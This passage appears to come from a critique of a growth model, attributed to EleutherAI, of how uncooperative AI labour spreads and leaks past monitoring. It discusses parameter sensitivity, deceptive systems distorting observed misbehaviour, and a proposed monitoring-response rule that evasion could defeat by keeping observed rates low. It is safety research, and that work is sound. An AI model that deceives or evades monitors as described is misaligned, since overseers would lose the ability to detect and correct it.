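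The sampled runs depend on these choices. Self-propagation varied between 0.85 and 1.35, so 70% of draws gave uncooperative labour an advantage, although the central estimate gives it none. The range for leakage worked against uncooperative labour, with about 37% of draws below half the central value. No data determine how far these two effects cancel out, so the 35% of runs that stayed below 10% shouldn't be read as a 35% chance of safety.

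EleutherAI also classified each run by its share after 220 units of the clock. By then, AI labour would have grown by a factor of about 10⁹⁵, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The crossing times in the faster runs are therefore more useful than long-run outcomes such as the 25% plateau.

The most consequential assumption is that all misbehaviour propagates itself. EleutherAI concedes that this isn't true today but expects more misbehaviour to propagate itself in future. If only a tenth did, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%. Halving leakage is enough to keep the share below the 10% line, so the central warning holds only if more than about half of misbehaviour propagates itself.

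Another objection is that deceptive systems could break the regularities a simple model relies on. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a visual introduction to the model, replies that deception would distort observed misbehaviour long before it could change the underlying rates of leakage and propagation. That may be true, but people estimate those rates from observed misbehaviour, so if the observations are distorted, the estimates will be wrong even if the rates are stable.

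### Adding a response to the equations

The model also assumes that nobody reacts to what they observe. EleutherAI replies that its results describe business as usual and are meant to show where a change of policy would matter. It also recommends that companies and governments prepare to respond quickly to signs of rising risk. The equations can include a simple response if monitoring effort grows with observed misbehaviour. As an illustration, multiply $F_m$ by

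$$R(\sigma)=\max\left(1,\ \frac{O_{\mathrm{obs}}(\sigma-\tau)\,q_u(\sigma-\tau)}{0.025}\right)$$

and leave $F_e$ unchanged. Effort stays at today's level until the observed rate exceeds 2.5%, then rises in proportion to it. The delay $\tau$ is the growth that takes place between an observation and the response.

When the other inputs are at their central values, the plateau falls from 25% to about 10% and monitoring effort is 2.8 times today's level. The observed rate falls much less, from 8.4% to 6.9%, because better monitoring finds more of the remaining misbehaviour. A government that judged the policy by the observed rate alone would greatly underestimate its effect. The rule also ignores the cost of moving labour from AI development to monitoring, and it would fail if evasion kept the observed rate below 2.5%.

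Once people respond, the speed of growth no longer cancels out. A delay of $D$ months corresponds to $\tau=\ln 2\times D/T$, where $T$ is the doubling time of AI labour in months. During a six-month delay, AI labour grows 2.3-fold if it doubles every five months and fourfold if it doubles every three. The delay lets the share rise further before the extra monitoring takes effect, but it doesn't change the plateau.

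The same problem already affects the repair rate. EleutherAI estimated $\rho$ by dividing AI labour's five-month doubling time by the roughly four months developers take to halve a known kind of misbehaviour. If AI labour doubled every ten months instead and repair took as long as before, $\rho$ would double and the share would settle near 15%. If AI labour doubled every three months, $\rho$ would fall to about 0.76 and the plateau would disappear. In this model, slowing AI development would therefore lower the risk, as long as developers kept fixing problems at their present pace.
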